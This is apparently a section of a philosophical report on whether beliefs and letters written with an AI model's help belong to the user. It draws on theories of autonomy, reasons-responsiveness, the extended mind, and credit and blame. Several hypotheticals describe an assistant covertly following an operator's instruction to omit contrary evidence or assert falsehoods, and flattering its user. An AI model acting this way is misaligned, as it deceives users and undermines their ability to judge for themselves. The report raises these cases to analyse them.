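This test is stricter than endorsement. A belief shaped by a concealed sponsor usually fails it, because most people would have resisted the sponsor had they known about him. The test works less well when the influence changes the person who answers the question. If months of praise have taught the tenant to like praise, she may see nothing wrong with having been won over by it. Christman's third condition would help only if the praise had inhibited her self-reflection, which would be hard to establish.

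Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, noticed another gap. In the version of the theory he discussed, the rationality condition covered only the reflection through which a desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted it to cover the present too. The tenant might form a sensible opinion in October and still hold it in spring despite new evidence against it, and having formed it sensibly wouldn't make up for that.

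Mele's own solution is that a value isn't autonomous if someone instilled it by bypassing a person's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her values, at least if she can't realistically get rid of it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that everyday influences may also bypass these capacities, and that theorists who appeal to bypassing don't claim it always removes responsibility. In one of Mele's examples, Carl has sworn off snacks for six months and still feels the urge to eat one a few times a day. If someone secretly implanted one more urge of the same strength, Carl could deal with it as he deals with the others.

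The tenant's evening with a chatbot was very different from Beth's night with the brainwashers, because the tenant could assess the arguments she saw. Bypassing is therefore a poor description of one-sided selection. Christman's question, whether she would have resisted had she known about the selection, is closer to the problem.

### Whether she would change her mind

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) start from responsibility instead of autonomy. They argue that a person is responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control*, which means that the action comes from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that is her own and "moderately reasons-responsive". Roughly, a mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if a person using it would recognise reasons to act differently in a pattern that makes sense,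 and would act on at least some of them.

The test keeps the way she decides fixed and changes the reasons. Suppose the council publishes a study showing that the cap would sharply reduce the number of homes for rent. Her decision responds to reasons if she would then hesitate to send the letter, but not if she would send it whatever the study found, however warmly she endorses her decision.

An assistant complicates the test because it's unclear what to keep fixed. Suppose a tenants' union has told the assistant to leave out evidence against the cap. The tenant would respond to the study if she heard of it, but the assistant would not mention it. The mechanism passes the test if it consists only of her own reasoning, but fails if it also includes the assistant that informs her. The assistant seems to be part of the mechanism if she gets everything she knows about the subject from it, but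 not if she also reads the local paper.

Fischer and Ravizza also hold that responsibility is historical, because the mechanism has to be the agent's own. A person makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves accepting that others may hold her accountable for what it produces. The tenant could do this for writing with an assistant, as drivers do for driving. It is harder to see how she could take responsibility for instructions that an operator has hidden from her.

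The ownership condition also gives Fischer a reply to the claim that all causes are alike. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, the philosopher Derk Pereboom discusses two of his own examples about a man called Plum. In one, someone manipulates Plum directly and immediately. In the other, someone designs Plum at the start of his life to act in a certain way later, and then leaves him alone. Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible only in the second case, because the mechanism is his own only in that case. Pereboom is not persuaded that this kind of difference makes Plum responsible, but it might still matter to a user. She has years after her upbringing ends to revise what it gave her, whereas an operator can adjust an assistant's replies for as long as the user keeps talking to it.

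### Is the assistant part of her mind?

So far this report has treated the assistant as an outside influence on the tenant's thinking, which some philosophers would question. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

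They apply this only to some tools. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts its contents. They add, less confidently, that he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. *Enacting Media* summarises the requirements as reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | The tenant's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
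| Reliably available | Yes | Mostly, while the service is running |
| Easy to consult | Yes | Yes |
| Automatically trusted | Yes | Often, though perhaps it shouldn't be |
| Endorsed in the past | Yes, he wrote the entries | Only for what she told it to remember |

An online service meets the first condition less reliably than a notebook does. New Scientist reports Clark's own concern that people who extend their minds into generative AI become vulnerable if the service goes down.

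The last row matters most. If the assistant keeps the tenant's notes about her lease and she looks up the renewal date, it works like Otto's notebook. If it writes a new argument about schools, it gives her something she has never believed. If she trusted that argument automatically, she would be more like someone who believes whatever a stranger tells her than like Otto.

Clark is more optimistic. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that combine brains with outside resources, and that remembering this should change how people see both the threats and the promise of AI. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, he predicts that people will routinely extend their minds "using various forms of more personalized A.I.", provided the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

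Unlike a notebook, an assistant may also have tendencies of its own, such as flattering the user or preferring one style of argument, and it may follow an operator's instructions. Suppose the notebook's manufacturer changed Otto's entries overnight to send him to a sponsor's gallery instead of the museum. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the manufacturer has tampered with his mind. Counting an assistant as part of the tenant's mind would therefore make hidden instructions a more serious wrong, but it would not make the resulting beliefs her own. The unwilling addict disowns his craving even though it is entirely inside his head.

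Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the extended mind thesis, accusing its defenders of mistaking a tool coupled to thinking for part of the thinking. By that reasoning, they joke, a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician was using it. They add that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention. A defender can answer that what matters is how the information guides behaviour, and that neurons don't look much like thoughts either. It is also disputed whether a language model's internal states have meaning of their own, so the objection may not apply equally to chatbots and notebooks.

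Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a language model can itself have an extended mind, but a difficulty they raise also applies to people. They built a chatbot that answers questions using Clark's published work. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas in their system a separate program fetches the passages and gives them to the model. They call this the *agency problem*. The tenant was in Otto's position when she asked what she would save. Someone using autocomplete is closer to the model's position, because suggestions appear whether or not she asks for them.

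*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) calls this "midtended" cognition, which lies between intention and extension. The system's output helps form a person's intention as well as carry it out. The term fits the paragraph about schools better than the comparison with the notebook does, because there was no earlier intention for the assistant to extend. The paper lists inauthenticity and the decline of creative ability among the possible risks.

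*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with *distributed cognition*, an approach to studying how people and tools share a task without assigning all of it to one person. This is a sensible way to study how the tenant's letter was produced, but only she signed it, and the council will hold her responsible for its contents.

### Credit and blame

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that people who use AI to produce something good deserve less credit than if they had made it themselves, but can deserve just as much blame if the result is harmful. Credit depends largely on skill and effort, which the AI has replaced, but a person who used neither can still be fully to blame for being careless.

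If a councillor admires the prose of the tenant's letter, most of the praise is misplaced. But if the letter's false claim about new buildings misleads the council, the tenant can't excuse herself by saying that the assistant wrote it, because she signed the letter and could have read the draft law.

A minister gets little credit for a speechwriter's best line but plenty of blame for a false statistic in the speech. AI extends this asymmetry between credit and blame to people who never had speechwriters, and who may not realise that signing a letter commits them to every sentence in it.

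Using an assistant seems to change what a writer deserves credit for. If the tenant had asked for the strongest objection to the cap, spent an hour checking it and changed her letter, she would deserve credit for that judgement, though not for the sentences. Her blame also seems to depend on what she could have found out. Failing to check a public document is careless, but she has a much better excuse for not discovering an instruction that the operator kept secret.

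Blaming the tenant doesn't excuse the operator. Frankfurt distinguishes being *fully* responsible from being *solely* responsible. If another person deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. Similarly, if an operator told the assistant to claim that new buildings are exempt, the operator can be fully to blame for the deception while the tenant is also to blame for repeating the claim without checking it.

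### Feeling that a text is yours

*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon measured it on a seven-point scale with 176 people. Everyone wrote an email without AI, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. Suggestions came only on request, were never longer than a sentence, and stayed grey until the writer accepted them.

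Despite this, people felt less ownership of the texts they had written with AI, by about 1 point for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter. They also found the work easier, by about 0.9 points, and raters judged the quality broadly similar. Some of the drop in ownership may be due to the kind of text rather than the AI, because each kind of help was used for a different kind of text. People might feel less attached to a proposal than to an email even if they wrote both alone.

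The test of personalisation is more convincing because it compared people doing the same tasks. Half of them got suggestions adapted to a sample of their own earlier writing. Their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher than the other half's, even though the share of their text that came from the AI was about 5 percentage points larger.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a suggestion in someone's own style may be easier for her to endorse, and endorsement is one of the things "mine" can mean. But the influence of style makes the feeling a bad guide to the other three meanings. A developer could make every user feel like an author by imitating her style well, even if she understood the argument no better. Conversely, a clerk may feel no ownership of a form letter he wrote entirely by himself, though he is still to blame if it is wrong.

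### Five kinds of help

The theories agree about easy cases but diverge as the assistant does more. The table gives each theory's condition for the result to be the writer's own.

| What the assistant does | Endorsement | History | Response to reasons | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects her spelling | She accepts the corrections | She wouldn't object to how it made them | Her reasoning is unchanged | Nearly all hers |
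| Suggests a counterargument, which she answers | She accepts her answer | She asked for it, or wouldn't have minded | She might have given way to it | For the answer |
| Drafts a text from her bullet points | She accepts the draft | She wouldn't object to how it chose the emphasis | She would revise the draft if she saw a reason to | For the points |
| Supplies a thesis, which she later defends well | She accepts the thesis | She wouldn't have resisted it had she known its source | She would drop it for a good reason | For the defence |
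| Writes a speech, which she delivers | She means what she says | She knows and accepts how it was written | She would cut a line she found to be false | For the delivery and the decision to give it |

Correcting only the spelling is the clearest case of help that leaves a text the writer's own, but many people ask an assistant to "improve" the text instead. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The rewrites had longer words, a more varied vocabulary and fewer first-person pronouns. They were also more abstract and used fewer words such as "because", so the narrators explained themselves less. When van Nuenen told the models to preserve the author's voice, the changes shrank by 32% but went in the same direction. Software that compared only style matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their originals, and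 did little better than chance with the other two models.

The rewrites mostly kept the meaning, so a storyteller could endorse every statement in hers and still have lost much of what showed that the story was her own. That loss doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the content of a complaint to the gas company, but it matters a good deal in a eulogy.

A possible objection to defining ownership by a belief's origin is that outside help can make a belief more a person's own. If the tenant asks what is wrong with the cap and finds an answer to the objection, she has tested an opinion that she previously just had. She can now defend it better, and she has shown that she was willing to consider giving it up.

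**When a model drafts a text from a user's bullet points**, the points are hers, but the order, confidence and emphasis come from the model. She can endorse these too, but only if she notices them, and people seldom edited AI drafts that made them look more extreme than they were. Of the theories in the table, the historical one provides the most useful question here, which is whether she would mind if she saw that the draft sounded confident because the model usually does.

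The theories disagree most about **a thesis that the assistant supplied and the user later defends well**. Mikhail Valdman argues in *Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires* that whether a desire is autonomous depends on whether the person has since engaged with it in the right sort of way, not on its origins. This fits how people talk about education, where a student who first heard an idea in a lecture has made it her own if she has argued about it for three years and can now answer its critics.

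Christman's theory could imply the opposite if she would have resisted the way she got the thesis, for example if the landlords' association had paid for it and she would have refused to listen had she known. It seems harsh to say that the belief is still not hers after three years of honest argument. But counting every good defence would be too generous, because clever people can defend almost anything. Someone who has spent three years collecting points in favour of a planted thesis has become better at protecting it without becoming more open to its faults. A fairer sign of ownership is whether she has ever given up part of it because an objection was right.

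A ghostwritten speech can be a speaker's own in most of the ways that matter politically. If she means it, understands it and would have cut anything false, her voters can hold her to it. They know that politicians have speechwriters, so they don't take the style as evidence of her talent. But readers of the tenant's letter may assume that the tenant chose the words. Signing one text can therefore be less honest than signing another, even if the division of labour was the same, and none of the theories of autonomy would reveal this difference.

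### Owning something to a degree

The theories handle degrees in different ways. For Frankfurt, a person either identifies with a desire or doesn't, but she may be in conflict with herself, and then there is no clear answer. Christman's conditions are also mostly met or not met, but they apply to one desire at a time, so a letter can be partly hers if seven of its ten claims meet them and three don't. Reasons-responsiveness comes in degrees. The tenant might change her mind in response to an official study but not an economist's article, or in response to either. Fischer and Ravizza set a threshold on this scale because they want to know whether she is responsible at all. Credit has no obvious threshold, since one can always give someone a little more or less.

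There is no good way to combine these into a single score. Calling a letter "60% hers" might mean that she typed 60% of the words, fully endorses 60% of the claims, or deserves 60% of the praise. A change that raises one of these figures can lower another, as personalised suggestions did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A university that wants to know whether a student can argue should care whether the student can defend the text, but if it is judging a poetry prize, it should care where the poem came from.

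Ownership can also change after the text is finished. *Beyond History* recounts Mele's view that full autonomy requires a person to be autonomous in developing an attitude, in continuing to hold it, and in how far it influences what she does. The tenant can't change the fact that the point about schools came from an assistant, but she can still ask the council how many families with children moved last year because of their rent, and write again if hardly any did.
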